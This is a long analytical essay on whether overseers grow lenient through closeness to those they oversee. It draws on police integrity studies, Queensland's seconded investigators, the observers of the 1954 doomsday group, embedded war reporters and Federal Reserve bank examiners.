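In the late 1990s, the criminologists Carl Klockars, Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and colleagues surveyed 3,235 officers in 30 American police agencies for *The Measurement of Police Integrity*, a study for the research arm of the US Justice Department. Because officers are unlikely to admit their own misconduct, they asked for opinions on 11 hypothetical incidents, ranging from accepting free meals to taking a bribe, beating a suspect and stealing from a crime scene. For each incident, officers rated how serious it was and said whether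 it broke the rules, what discipline should follow and what discipline actually would. They also said whether they would report a colleague who did it, and whether most of their fellow officers would.

The last two questions measure the code of silence, the informal rule against reporting other officers. For each of the four incidents that officers considered least serious, including a colleague's minor drunk-driving accident, most said they would not report it. Most said they would report theft, bribery or the beating of a suspect.

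Agencies differed widely, which the averages don't show. In one big-city force with a good reputation, most officers would have reported the seven more serious incidents. In another, with a long history of scandal, there was no incident that a majority would have reported, not even theft from a crime scene.

These answers record only what officers say they would do. The true code of silence is probably stronger, because officers risk nothing by saying on a questionnaire that they would report a colleague. In Queensland, an officer named Rick Flori released footage of police beating a handcuffed man. Prosecutors charged Flori with misconduct in public office, which carried up to seven years in prison, while the officers involved kept their jobs. A jury later acquitted Flori.

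The differences between agencies matter more than the averages for a watchdog that borrows its investigators, because seconding officers from the second force looks much riskier than seconding them from the first. But the surveys covered officers working in their own agencies, who may well behave differently when their job is to investigate misconduct.

### Whether misconduct spreads between officers

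If colleagues affect an officer's standards, working beside the police might also affect an investigator's. The closest research concerns officers' influence on one another. It is hard to do well because similar people tend to end up together. Several dishonest officers in one group may have corrupted one another, or they may have been dishonest already and sought each other out.

The behavioural economists Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart dealt with this by following officers as they changed groups. According to PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* (2019), they used data on about 35,000 members of London's Metropolitan Police from 2011 to 2014 to see how a group's record changed after a colleague with a history of alleged misconduct arrived. For every 10% increase in the share of an officer's peers with such a history, the officer's own chance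 of misconduct in the next three months rose by nearly 8%. Officers' chances of misconduct also fell when the number of such peers went down.

This is a large effect, and the researchers followed officers between groups, which makes a causal explanation more plausible than if they had only compared good and bad groups. However, they counted allegations, not proven misconduct. Allegations could rise without any change in behaviour if a notorious officer's arrival made supervisors or the public watch the whole group more closely.

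*Network Effects in Police Use of Force* (Ba, Holz and Rivera, 2019) examines how Chicago officers behaved after someone they had attended the police academy with was injured on duty. They used substantially more force over the following week, and more civilians were hurt. Self-selection cannot explain this, because a random lottery had determined which officers attended the academy together. But the trigger was an injury to a friend, so the result is better evidence of fear or anger than of declining standards.

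*Is Police Misconduct Contagious?* (Simpson and Kirk, 2022) found no contagion in Dallas. The study used data on more than 1.1 million emergency calls answered by 3,475 officers to identify who had worked together. An officer's risk of misconduct was associated with the officer's own past misconduct and the neighbourhood patrolled, but not with the disciplined misconduct of partners who attended the same calls. The two studies may be compatible, because sharing a call is much briefer than belonging to the same working group, and formal discipline is a narrower measure than allegations. The Dallas result is also only observational.

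All three studies measure how officers behave, not how overseers judge them. An investigator could sit among police for years without taking a bribe or hitting anyone, and still come to see a colleague's use of force as reasonable. The London result makes such a shift more believable, but doesn't show that it happens.

### Former and serving police officers as investigators

The argument for using insiders is that they know where to look. Le Grand told the 2022 inquiry that police never write down much of what they know, but share it with each other out of a sense of fraternity. An outsider may not know that this information exists. He also cited operational security and the extra officers a watchdog can call on in the field, and said the need for successful investigations outweighed the risks of police culture. Others submitted that seconded detectives bring current training and legal powers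 that are hard to find elsewhere.

Le Grand was defending a system he had helped to run, but his argument is good. The problem is difficult because the fraternity that gives a seconded officer access to unwritten information might also make the officer lenient. A watchdog that cut those ties would lose some of that information.

Outsiders can also be misled. The first American police commissions, which reformers set up from the 1880s onwards, consisted of political appointees who knew little about policing. *Civilian Oversight of Law Enforcement*, by De Angelis, Rosenthal and Buchner, reports that these appointees tended to become highly deferential to police executives. Someone who cannot assess an explanation independently may have to accept it. *Civilian Oversight* (2021), a review by the Council on Criminal Justice's Task Force on Policing, notes that some more recent boards have a reputation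 for ineffectiveness because their members adopt the police point of view after working with officers. Other members become hostile to the police, which also compromises their objectivity.

The 2022 inquiry accepted that seconded officers created a risk of "institutional capture", even without bad intent. Yet the scandal that led to the inquiry involved too much zeal. In 2019 an officer seconded to the Crime and Corruption Commission charged seven Logan City councillors and their mayor with fraud. The charges left the council without enough members to function, and the state government dissolved it. Almost two years later prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence.

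The inquiry was concerned that police investigators tend to look for individual crimes and criminal charges, even where discipline or a change in procedures would be the better response. This concern did not involve sympathy with fellow officers, because the accused were politicians. An investigator's background can therefore bias a judgement towards severity as well as leniency, depending on who is under investigation.

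Queensland's Human Rights Commissioner suggested borrowing officers from other states or countries, who would have police skills but less loyalty to the local force. The inquiry saw no ready supply of suitable people, and newcomers would need long training in local practice. It decided that secondments should continue, with more civilian investigators and mostly civilian leadership in corruption work, but it set no limit on the number of police.

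Later in 2022 another inquiry, led by Judge Deborah Richards into how Queensland's police responded to domestic violence, recommended a separate unit to handle all complaints about police. Current and former officers would make up no more than 40% of the investigators in any of its offices after six years and no more than 25% after ten. In *Reforming Queensland's police complaints system*, Prenzler and Maguire (2023) praised this as a practical answer to capture. They had advised Richards, and Michael Maguire had previously run the Northern Ireland office on which she modelled the unit, so they were not neutral. In September 2025 Prenzler and Ransley were still urging parliament to implement the proposal in full.

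There seems to be no good evidence for 25%, 40% or any other limit. To find out whether a police background changes investigators' conclusions, researchers would have to give the same case files to investigators with and without one, or randomly assign complaints to the two groups. No published study appears to have done either. Ordinary case records are a poor substitute because a watchdog may give its hardest cases to experienced detectives.

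The nearest evidence is on complainant satisfaction. *Reconciling stakeholder interests in police complaints and discipline systems* (Prenzler, Mihinjac and Porter, 2013) compiles surveys from many countries. Most complainants were dissatisfied wherever police dominated the process, and satisfaction was little higher in systems that involved both police and outsiders. In Northern Ireland, where an independent Police Ombudsman investigates almost every complaint, 59% of complainants were satisfied overall and 72% thought the staff were impartial.

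An official inspection in 2011 found that about 41% of the Ombudsman's investigators had a police background. The inspectors implied that this was slightly too high for public confidence but concluded that the office mostly had the safeguards it needed. In Israel, by contrast, most complainants were dissatisfied with an external agency that employed former officers from the force it investigated. So employing former officers doesn't have to ruin a watchdog's reputation, at least where the watchdog has real control over the process. The Ombudsman also had a direct role in discipline, which most of the other bodies lacked.

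However, complainants' satisfaction is a weak guide to whether the findings were right. In a 1994 survey in Queensland, 76% of complainants whose cases police officers resolved informally were satisfied with the process, compared with 40% of those whose cases were formally investigated. The informal cases were probably less serious, and a prompt apology may satisfy people more than a long inquiry, even an accurate one.

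### The evidence on civilian oversight

The case for independent oversight of the police rests mostly on repeated scandals, official inquiries and public opinion. The Task Force on Policing concluded that there was no rigorous research on the effects of oversight or on which model works best. Studies conflict even on whether oversight leads to more findings against officers. A 2006 study found that American forces with external civilian oversight were less likely to uphold complaints. A 2016 study of eight cities found that independent civilian review raised the odds of upholding an allegation by 78%. If a force previously upheld 10% of allegations, that increase would bring the rate to about 16.5%.

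Neither result establishes cause. In a survey of 97 American oversight bodies, nearly eight in ten began in response to a local crisis over excessive force or racial bias, so places with oversight may already have had worse problems. And upholding more complaints is an improvement only if the additional complaints are true.

Krishnamurthy (2023), in *The Democratic Deficit in American Policing*, tried more carefully to isolate the effect of oversight boards. Using data on 242 large American cities from 1980 to 2020, he compared changes in cities that created a board with changes over the same years in similar cities that did not. He found that in the five years after a board began work, there was no detectable reduction in police killings, low-level arrests or the racial disparities in either, and no improvement in the rate at which police solved homicides.

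Krishnamurthy attributes this mainly to weak powers, since 89.5% of the boards could not discipline officers. His study is therefore better evidence about powerless boards than about captured ones. Even a board that judged every complaint fairly would have had much the same effect on these figures if the police chief could ignore its findings.

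## Observers who joined a doomsday group in 1954

The police officers whom Queensland's watchdog borrowed had ties to the force long before they investigated it. Participant observers are researchers who study a group by taking part in its life, openly or under cover. They usually start as outsiders, so their work gives a better idea of how closeness alone affects an observer.

Participant observation has no fixed procedure. Becker (1958), in *Problems of inference and proof in participant observation*, noted that researchers did not agree on what the term covered. He wrote that sociologists usually chose the method to understand a particular organisation or problem, not to demonstrate general relationships. Researchers accept its risks because people behave differently in front of strangers. Once members of a group are used to an observer, they behave as usual and talk more freely about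 sensitive subjects. A secretive group may admit only people who appear to be converts.

### The group and its observers

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in suburban Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by telepathy. In 1954 she predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect her followers beforehand. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian, who ran a discussion group in East Lansing, Michigan.

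The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter learned of the prediction from a newspaper. They wanted to test their theory that committed believers who support one another respond to a failed prophecy by holding on to their beliefs and seeking more converts. The three men and several paid observers joined the group, posing as believers. One observer, Liz Williams, told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man who rescued her from a flood. Within a month she was constantly at their home.

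The three psychologists told the story in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). No saucers came, and early on 21 December Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Her followers had turned away most reporters before that night, but now they contacted the press themselves. The psychologists concluded that their theory was right, and that the faith of Martin and the Laugheads had remained "firm, unshaken and lasting". The case helped to launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and change some of those beliefs or actions to reduce it.

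The book conceded that the observers had probably affected such a small group, but said that they stayed as passive as circumstances allowed.

### Kelly's archival re-examination

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the observers' notes from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan. According to the notes, the group called Riecken "Brother Henry" and credited him with high spiritual rank. He wrote at the time that he "could have taken over the movement" if he had brought it any kind of message.

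Riecken's influence mattered most on the night the prophecy failed. Martin first tried to rescue the prediction with a message. Riecken called it "pretty dense", pressed the others to admit that the prophecy had failed, and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied at length that he had given up nearly everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin "brightened up fantastically", Festinger noted, and began to write the message about the cancelled flood.

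The speech and the message, two of the book's most striking pieces of evidence, therefore came straight after a performance by Riecken, one of its authors. Kelly concludes that Riecken drove both. That may be slightly too strong for the message, because Martin had already tried once to explain the failure before he intervened. She might have reached something similar without him, but nobody can now find out, and the study was supposed to show how believers react when they have only each other for support.

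The observers also strengthened the group's beliefs just by turning up. Martin described the unexplained arrival of Williams and another observer, Frank Nall, as a sign that people were being drawn to the movement, and according to the observers' notes, she took it as independent confirmation. Williams later pretended to channel extraterrestrial messages for one member. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* puts the authors and paid observers at a third of the membership, though that depends on who counts as a member. The book lists 33 people as attending meetings in East Lansing but describes only eight of them as heavily committed.

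Kelly also argues that the book misreported what the group did. The book's argument depends on recruitment being rare before the prophecy failed and common afterwards. The book states that apparently none of the fifty or more recipients of Laughead's first announcement published it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September 1954. Before the flood date, Festinger and Schachter watched Laughead and others press five teenage boys to join, which they described in their notes as "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids". On Christmas Day, when recruitment should have been at its height, a newly arrived observer saw no sign of it.

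Some of this evidence is open to dispute. Several of the notes date from 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier appointed time, so the authors could count the recruiting as a response to disappointment. It is harder to explain the *Roundhouse* article that way, or the messages from that spring in which the extraterrestrials told Martin to spread the news.

A sealed box of Martin's prophecies is the most awkward case for the authors. In the book, a believer keeps the box and won't break the seal even to retrieve his own papers. The authors present this as an example of lasting faith. According to the notes, Riecken had gained access to the box by claiming to be an "earthly verifier" for the extraterrestrials, then handed it to one of the paid observers.

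None of the three authors lived to answer these charges. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that the focus on recruitment seemed narrow, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs in general. Kelly had anticipated this objection, arguing that the authors' own standard requires belief in the specific prophecy to survive. He notes that the group soon dissolved, and that in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine she had not really expected saucers to pick her up physically. He treats her statement as a recantation, but it could also be a way of saving the prophecy by reinterpreting it, especially as Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted up.

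In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post that QOSHE republished, the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones responded to a *New Yorker* article on the controversy. They argue that thousands of later experiments support dissonance theory, and that it never predicted that believers would always become more fervent or stay that way forever. They do not defend the fieldwork, whose methods they call highly subjective.

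Kelly believes the misrepresentation was deliberate. That is harder to prove than selective reporting, which seems well supported. Festinger's own accounts also conflict: in 1957 he wrote that the group's 25 to 30 members "believed completely" in the messages, a year after the book had described widespread doubt.

### Whether the group changed its observers

The records from 1954 give strong evidence that the observers changed the group and very little that the group won them over. None of them came to believe in the flood. Williams privately thought the woman she faked messages for was stupid, and admitted to hating her. If the authors had adopted the group's outlook, their book should have resembled Martin and Laughead's account of themselves, but it resembled the theory the authors had brought with them.

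Williams came closest to identifying with the people she was watching. She cared for the Laugheads' youngest child and wrote of feeling maternal affection for her. When Charles Laughead's sister reported that the children might be neglected, a university psychologist came to the house. Williams stopped the psychologist, revealed herself as a researcher, and told her to suspend the investigation and check the story with her boss. University officials then told the psychologist to drop the matter. Williams may have acted partly out of affection, but she also had a study to protect, which alone could explain what she did.

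The case is therefore a poor example of co-optation, but it shows a separate problem for any overseer who takes part in the events under review. An observer with no sympathy for the group may still reach a wrong conclusion because they helped create the evidence.

### Over-rapport and its remedies

The sociologist S. M. Miller used the term "over-rapport" in a short 1952 note to describe observers who grow too close to the people they study. He had become friendly with the leaders of a local trade union while studying them. They trusted him with delicate information, but he then found it nearly impossible to question their basic attitudes without damaging the relationship, and he dropped some lines of inquiry. This was enough to distort his research even if he did not adopt the leaders' opinions, and a reader of the finished work could not have seen which questions he had stopped asking.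 A bank examiner with a desk inside the bank could start avoiding certain questions in the same way.

Thorne (1979), who had been a participant observer in the movement against the Vietnam War draft, wrote that fieldworkers after Miller were advised to avoid too much involvement, aim for neutrality, and feel empathy but not sympathy for their subjects. She objected that this advice prescribes moderate involvement in every setting, although settings differ in how much neutrality they allow. The advice is also hard to apply, because observers who have come to sympathise with their subjects may sincerely believe that they feel only empathy.

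Becker proposed checks on the evidence instead of the observer's feelings. Researchers should record whether someone volunteered a statement or made it in answer to the observer, and whether others were present. They should also give readers enough detail to judge how each conclusion arose. These checks would have helped in 1954, when Laughead gave his speech about doubt in answer to a plea from Riecken. The book's readers would have given the speech less weight had they known that. The observers did keep frank notes, and nobody could have reconstructed their influence seventy years later without them.

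### Embedded reporters in Iraq

Over-rapport is hard to measure because fieldworkers seldom study the same group both from close up and from a distance. War reporting comes closer to providing that comparison. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon embedded more than 600 journalists in military units, where they lived, ate and travelled with the troops and relied on them for protection. Other reporters covered the war independently.

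*Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2004) analysed 291 articles from four large American newspapers. The articles covered the first five days of ground operations in Iraq in 2003, Afghanistan in 2001 and the Gulf War in 1991. Coders rated each article's tone towards the military and how trustworthy it made the troops appear. *A Comparison of Embedded and Nonembedded Print Coverage of the U.S. Invasion* (Haigh, Pfau and colleagues, 2006) repeated the analysis on 452 articles from the same newspapers about the invasion of Iraq and three weeks of the occupation in November 2004.

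In the table, higher scores are more favourable to the military. The last column gives each gap in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages and spreads.

| Study | Measure | Embedded | Not embedded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfau and colleagues | Tone (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.42 | 1.0 |
| Pfau and colleagues | Trust (1–5) | 4.66 | 3.92 | 1.0 |
| Haigh and colleagues | Tone (1–7) | 4.48 | 4.13 | 0.5 |
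| Haigh and colleagues | Trust (1–7) | 4.68 | 4.15 | 0.8 |

The first study found large gaps between embedded and non-embedded articles, but its comparison mixes wars. It rated the tone of 145 non-embedded articles but only 120 articles of any kind from Iraq, so some of the non-embedded articles must have come from other wars. Average tone differed by at most 0.4 points between the three wars, so the mixing probably can't explain the whole gap in tone. The second study avoids this problem and found smaller effects. Whether a reporter was embedded accounted for about 4% of the variation in tone and 7% in trust, though the study included only 50 embedded articles.

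Defense Department public affairs staff coded the articles in both studies. Pfau and colleagues argue that any bias would have affected both kinds of article equally. That is not certain, because the coders also worked out from each article whether its author was embedded, and military staff might respond especially warmly to stories reported from among the troops.

A more favourable tone is not necessarily less accurate. In the first study, the embedded reporters were closer to neutral (4 on the seven-point scale) than the others. Sean Aday, Steven Livingston and Maeve Hebert, who studied television coverage of the war, found that embedded reporters had among the highest shares of neutral stories. Neither newspaper study checked the articles against what had happened.

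### Access, subject matter and identification

Some direct evidence suggests that reporters identified with their units. Pfau and colleagues quote one saying "we absolutely want our unit to be successful", and television correspondents often said "we" when they described the advance on Baghdad. But several other things could have produced the gap in tone.

Embedded reporters saw mostly soldiers. Newswatch's *'Embed' programme for US media in Iraq was a 'victory'* (2008) describes a study by the sociologist Andrew Lindner of 742 articles by 156 reporters from the first six weeks of the Iraq war. Independent reporters covered combat nearly as often as embedded ones but were at least twice as likely to quote Iraqis and to cover civilian deaths. Reporters stationed in Baghdad covered the war's local consequences well. This suggests that coverage depended a good deal on where reporters were and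 whom they could interview, whatever they felt about the troops.

The embedded articles also focused much more on particular people and incidents, scoring 4.56 out of 5 on this measure in the first study against 2.82 for the rest. A story about one soldier's day will probably be kinder to the military than a story about strategy, even when the same person writes both, and neither study adjusted for this. The programme also had rules, and Contexts' *Controlling the Media in Iraq* notes that media watchdogs criticised it as often restrictive. A reporter can obey a restriction without sympathising with the people who imposed it.

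A fairer test would compare embedded and independent accounts of the same event, or one reporter's work before and during an attachment. Identification should also grow with time. Haigh and colleagues found that coverage became slightly more positive as the days passed, but they did not report whether embedded reporters' coverage changed faster than that of other reporters.

Embedded reporters gained information, which counts in their favour. Coders in the second study rated their articles as more authoritative than those of non-embedded reporters, at 5.24 out of 7 against 4.76, although this too was only the impression of military staff. Embedding on this scale did not make coverage of the war as a whole unusually favourable. Pfau and colleagues found an average tone of 3.70 for Iraq, between 3.50 for Afghanistan and 3.90 for the Gulf War, perhaps because the same newspapers also printed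 work by independent reporters.

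## Bank examiners stationed inside the banks they supervise

Examiners from the US Federal Reserve can spend up to five years working inside a single large bank. They question its executives, read its internal records and rate how well its managers control risk. A poor rating can lead to limits on dividends and mergers, so the bank has a lot to gain from a sympathetic examiner.

### What counts as regulatory capture

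The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 explanation of regulatory capture is based on material interest. A rule may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a handful of companies and cost each member of the public almost nothing, so the companies put far more effort into influencing it. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture*, a short online essay, adds that officials who expect to work in the industry next have a reason not to offend it.

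The law professor James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for a way regulators can come to favour an industry without being offered money or a job. In his account, regulators lean towards the views of people they see as members of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people they know socially. An examiner who meets the same successful bankers every day is exposed to all three influences.

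It is hard to tell cultural capture from honest agreement, since a banker's argument may be right. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book containing Kwak's essay, wanted stricter proof before anyone alleged capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues adapt work by Carpenter and others into a definition that requires both that a policy go against the public interest and that industry influence on policymakers caused it.

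This standard is hard to meet for a bank examination. Anyone alleging capture has to know what the right finding would have been and show that the examiners would have reached it without the bank's influence. Cultural capture does not fit the second requirement well because, as Wei and colleagues note, the industry may only be taking advantage of existing social ties.

### The Beim report

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises most of the largest American banks. For years it stationed examiners called relationship managers inside them and sent in a risk specialist when an area needed a detailed review.

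In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had not foreseen the financial crisis. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reports that Beim had unlimited access, eight senior staff and an understanding that the results would stay secret. Almost nobody noticed when a commission on the crisis released his 27-page report in 2011, along with hundreds of other documents.

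Beim wrote that a number of people thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had therefore been less forceful in finding problems and following them up. Risk specialists complained that relationship managers controlled access to the banks. One manager told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove that quotation, and he refused.

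Beim later said that some of this came from examiners' natural wish to stay on good terms with people they saw every day. Examiners also depend on a bank's staff for information. The law requires a bank to provide whatever the New York Fed asks for, but this helps little when an examiner doesn't know what to ask for. A friendly banker might volunteer that information.

But much of the deference Beim described was towards superiors at the New York Fed. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, and layers of review and a habit of consensus weakened their findings. Before the crisis, officials had noticed risk building and heard long presentations about it, but according to Beim, none of those meetings led to a decision to act. An indecisive supervisor benefits a bank much as a captured one would, so weak supervision alone can't show which problem a regulator has.

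Beim himself had encouraged closer contact with the banks in 1997, when he advised the New York Fed to learn more about their businesses and monitor them continuously instead of relying on one year-end examination. In 2009 he mainly recommended hiring outspoken experts and rewarding examiners who contradicted their managers.

### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

The New York Fed then began to station risk specialists inside the banks as well. It renamed the relationship managers "business-line specialists", and both groups answered to the senior Fed official at the bank. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, joined the team at Goldman Sachs in October 2011. The New York Fed fired her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and in 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published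 extracts from the recordings.

Michael Silva, who led the examiners at Goldman, had helped Beim with his investigation, so he knew about the problems it had found. In January 2012 Goldman told the examiners about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander. Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, which would reduce the capital Santander needed. Silva put Goldman's fee at $40 million. He called the deal "legal but shady" and wanted to make Goldman nervous.

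Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a statement of no objection from the New York Fed. A Goldman executive replied that the clause was there for the firm's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards, a Fed lawyer praised Goldman's thoroughness, and an examiner worried that pressing too hard might discourage the firm from disclosing such deals.

The examiner's remark shows how a need for information can make a supervisor cautious. But the New York Fed's general counsel had already warned Silva not to claim powers that the Fed did not have. The team might have dropped the matter for that reason even if nobody had worried about upsetting Goldman.

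Segarra's main task was to decide whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. One Goldman executive had told examiners there was "no one policy per se", and another said the firm had no definition of a conflict. Segarra concluded that there was no adequate policy, and legal and compliance specialists stationed at other banks agreed with her. In May a business-line specialist pointed out that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts.

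Silva then urged Segarra to drop her finding. He suggested she say instead that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" but had to improve it dramatically. She refused, though she was willing to let her superiors overrule her after she submitted her conclusion. About a week later Silva fired her, saying that the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgement for everyone else's.

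Two former bank examiners who read Goldman's code of conduct for ProPublica said it fell short of the Fed's guidance, which supports Segarra's conclusion. But Silva's version would still have included criticism of Goldman, and he told her her insistence would make him lose the whole case. He said the Fed's own lawyers had decided that Goldman did have a policy. The pressure he described came from inside the Fed, which fits Beim's account of consensus at least as well as it fits capture by Goldman.

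Segarra also alleged that Silva had feared Goldman would suffer financially if its clients learned how badly it complied with the rules on conflicts of interest. If so, he may have had a respectable reason, because supervisors are supposed to keep banks sound and so share some of a bank's interest in avoiding a panic. Silva had been central to the New York Fed's response in September 2008, and told his team that the experience still influenced his thinking.

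The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, and rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. Goldman called her claims about the bank "just plain wrong" and said she had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there. In the recordings, she sometimes interrupts people, including her bosses. But her manager, Johnathon Kim, praised her skill at finding gaps. He also advised her to sound less conclusive and to seek a consensus before using the word "definitely", which were habits Beim had warned against.

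Segarra fits a simple theory of capture poorly. She had worked for large banks and wanted to work for Goldman, yet she was one of its toughest examiners. She and the colleagues she considered too lenient all worked inside Goldman, so being stationed there can't by itself explain why they disagreed. She drew on her experience of compliance programmes at other banks when she challenged colleagues' favourable assessments of Goldman.

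The problem went beyond one abrasive examiner. ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan* reports that examiners at another bank complained they could not do their jobs and that some asked for transfers. But journalists selected the published extracts, and recordings made mostly around one team can't show how common such behaviour was.

Segarra sued in October 2013 under a law that protects employees of banking agencies who report a possible violation of a law or regulation. In *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014), a federal court dismissed the case. It held that the law did not cover reports about breaches of advisory guidance, such as the Fed's letter on compliance, and that it protected employees for providing information but not for refusing to change it.

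The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of Segarra's claims against three Fed employees in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015). In a separate order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), it also rejected her claim against the New York Fed itself. No court decided whether her account was true. Under the district court's reading, this law gives examiners little protection when they report that a bank falls short of guidance, although applying guidance was the main task the New York Fed had given her.

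### What the Federal Reserve changed

In November 2014 the Federal Reserve announced a review of whether it was too close to the banks it supervised (Fortune, *Stung by criticism, Fed will review how it supervises large banks*, 2014). In *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, Dudley (2014) told a Senate committee what the Fed had already changed. A 16-member committee from across the Federal Reserve System, with only three members from the New York Fed, now oversaw the 15 most important institutions. Examiners compared several banks on the same issue at once and spent more time at headquarters. They still had to move to another institution after three to five years.

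A banker will find it harder to win over a committee than an examiner who works inside the bank. But the committee knows about the bank largely through examiners' reports, so it can't correct for a finding if someone softened it before the committee saw it. The 2014 review was to look into this by asking whether decision-makers received enough information and how they heard about disagreements. The committee also adds another layer of collective decision-making, which Beim had blamed for weakening findings.

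The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) that the Federal Reserve had not finished its framework for managing risks such as capture, and warned that this might limit the Fed's ability to manage them. By then a former Goldman employee had admitted to illegally obtaining confidential documents from a friend at the New York Fed, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. That case is firmer evidence of a personal tie overriding a supervisor's duty than anything in the Segarra recordings, though it did not involve a lenient finding.

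### Banks that state and federal supervisors examine in turn

One dispute at one bank can't show whether closer supervisors are generally more lenient. Comparing different regulators' ratings isn't enough either, because the stricter regulator may supervise weaker banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave the same American banks, which they examine in turn. The law fixes the intervals, so a troubled bank can't wait for the milder supervisor, and a strict supervisor can't pick out the worst banks.

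Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often, so a bank's rating could fall and rise as its supervisor changed. Banks also reported worse asset quality under federal supervision.

The more lenient state supervisors were towards a bank relative to federal supervisors, the more likely the bank was to end up in severe distress. This suggests that much of the leniency was a mistake, rather than a result of knowing local banks better. State regulators disputed some of the data and objected that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system. That concern is reasonable, although the researchers' employer could not have influenced the order of the examinations.

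The study does not isolate the effect of closeness. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in staff and money and in how much regulators care about the local economy. A state official with no loyalty to the bankers may still avoid a downgrade because it could reduce lending in a struggling town, and an understaffed office may miss problems. The researchers found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. They also did not compare long contact with short contact, since both kinds of supervisor only visited the banks.

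### Evidence that proximity improves supervision

Research on distance gives a more favourable picture of closeness. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied banks whose American regulator had closed the field offices that supervised them. These banks paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks in the same place at the same time, which raised their risk of failure, partly because their supervisors were now farther away. On average, the local examiners had evidently been restraining the banks, since their departure should have made little difference if they had been thoroughly captured. But they worked from nearby offices, so the finding may not apply to examiners stationed inside banks.

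Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) studied on-site work directly in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, using 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies (firms that own banks) between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each rating from the company's previous ratings, its finances and market data, which together explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. They treated the rest as a mixture of the examiner's private information and judgement.

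Ratings from on-site examinations differed from the prediction by 0.027 of a grade more than ratings from off-site ones, about 12% of the average difference. Ratings from examiners based more than 50 miles away were 0.033 of a grade closer to the prediction. The on-site effect appeared mainly at privately held companies, where outsiders have the least information. Beyhaghi and colleagues conclude that examiners learn things on site that are not in the public data.

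That is plausible, but a favour to a friendly manager would also move a rating away from the prediction, and outsiders are least able to notice favours at private companies. After unexpectedly lenient ratings, the share of loans in default or close to it was 0.1 percentage points higher, against an average of 1.3%. If the leniency had reflected good news that only the examiner knew, bad loans should have become rarer. However, the researchers also associate leniency with greater risk-taking afterwards, so bad loans could have risen even if some of the leniency reflected real insight. This result covers all lenient ratings, so it does not show that on-site examiners in particular were too lenient.

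Examiners also differ for reasons unrelated to closeness. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) found in *Noisy Experts?* that an examiner's identity helps predict a bank's rating even when the bank's finances are held constant. Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that some examiners were persistently tougher than others, regardless of their access to information. A new examiner may therefore change a bank's rating even if the previous one was fully independent.

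### Rotation as a remedy

Moving examiners between banks limits how long they can build relationships with bank staff, but it also loses some of what they have learned about each bank. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency require examiners in key roles at large banks to rotate every five years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rotates its examiners in charge, but not the case managers who serve as the main contacts for large banks.

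FDIC officials said their rotation rule did not apply to case managers, who do not always work on site. GAO considered this too narrow, because case managers have important decision-making powers and deal with bank executives regularly. Examiners at two banks told GAO about biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with banks that may have been improper. GAO recommended rotating case managers, but the FDIC disagreed. GAO's 109 interviews were not a representative sample, but they suggest that a rule based on where staff work can miss close relationships between banks and off-site staff.

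GAO was responding to the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023. Supervisors had identified many problems at both banks as early as 2018 but had taken no enforcement action. Rotating examiners might have brought in someone more willing to act, but it would not have given the Federal Reserve the enforceable standards on governance and risk management that GAO said it lacked.

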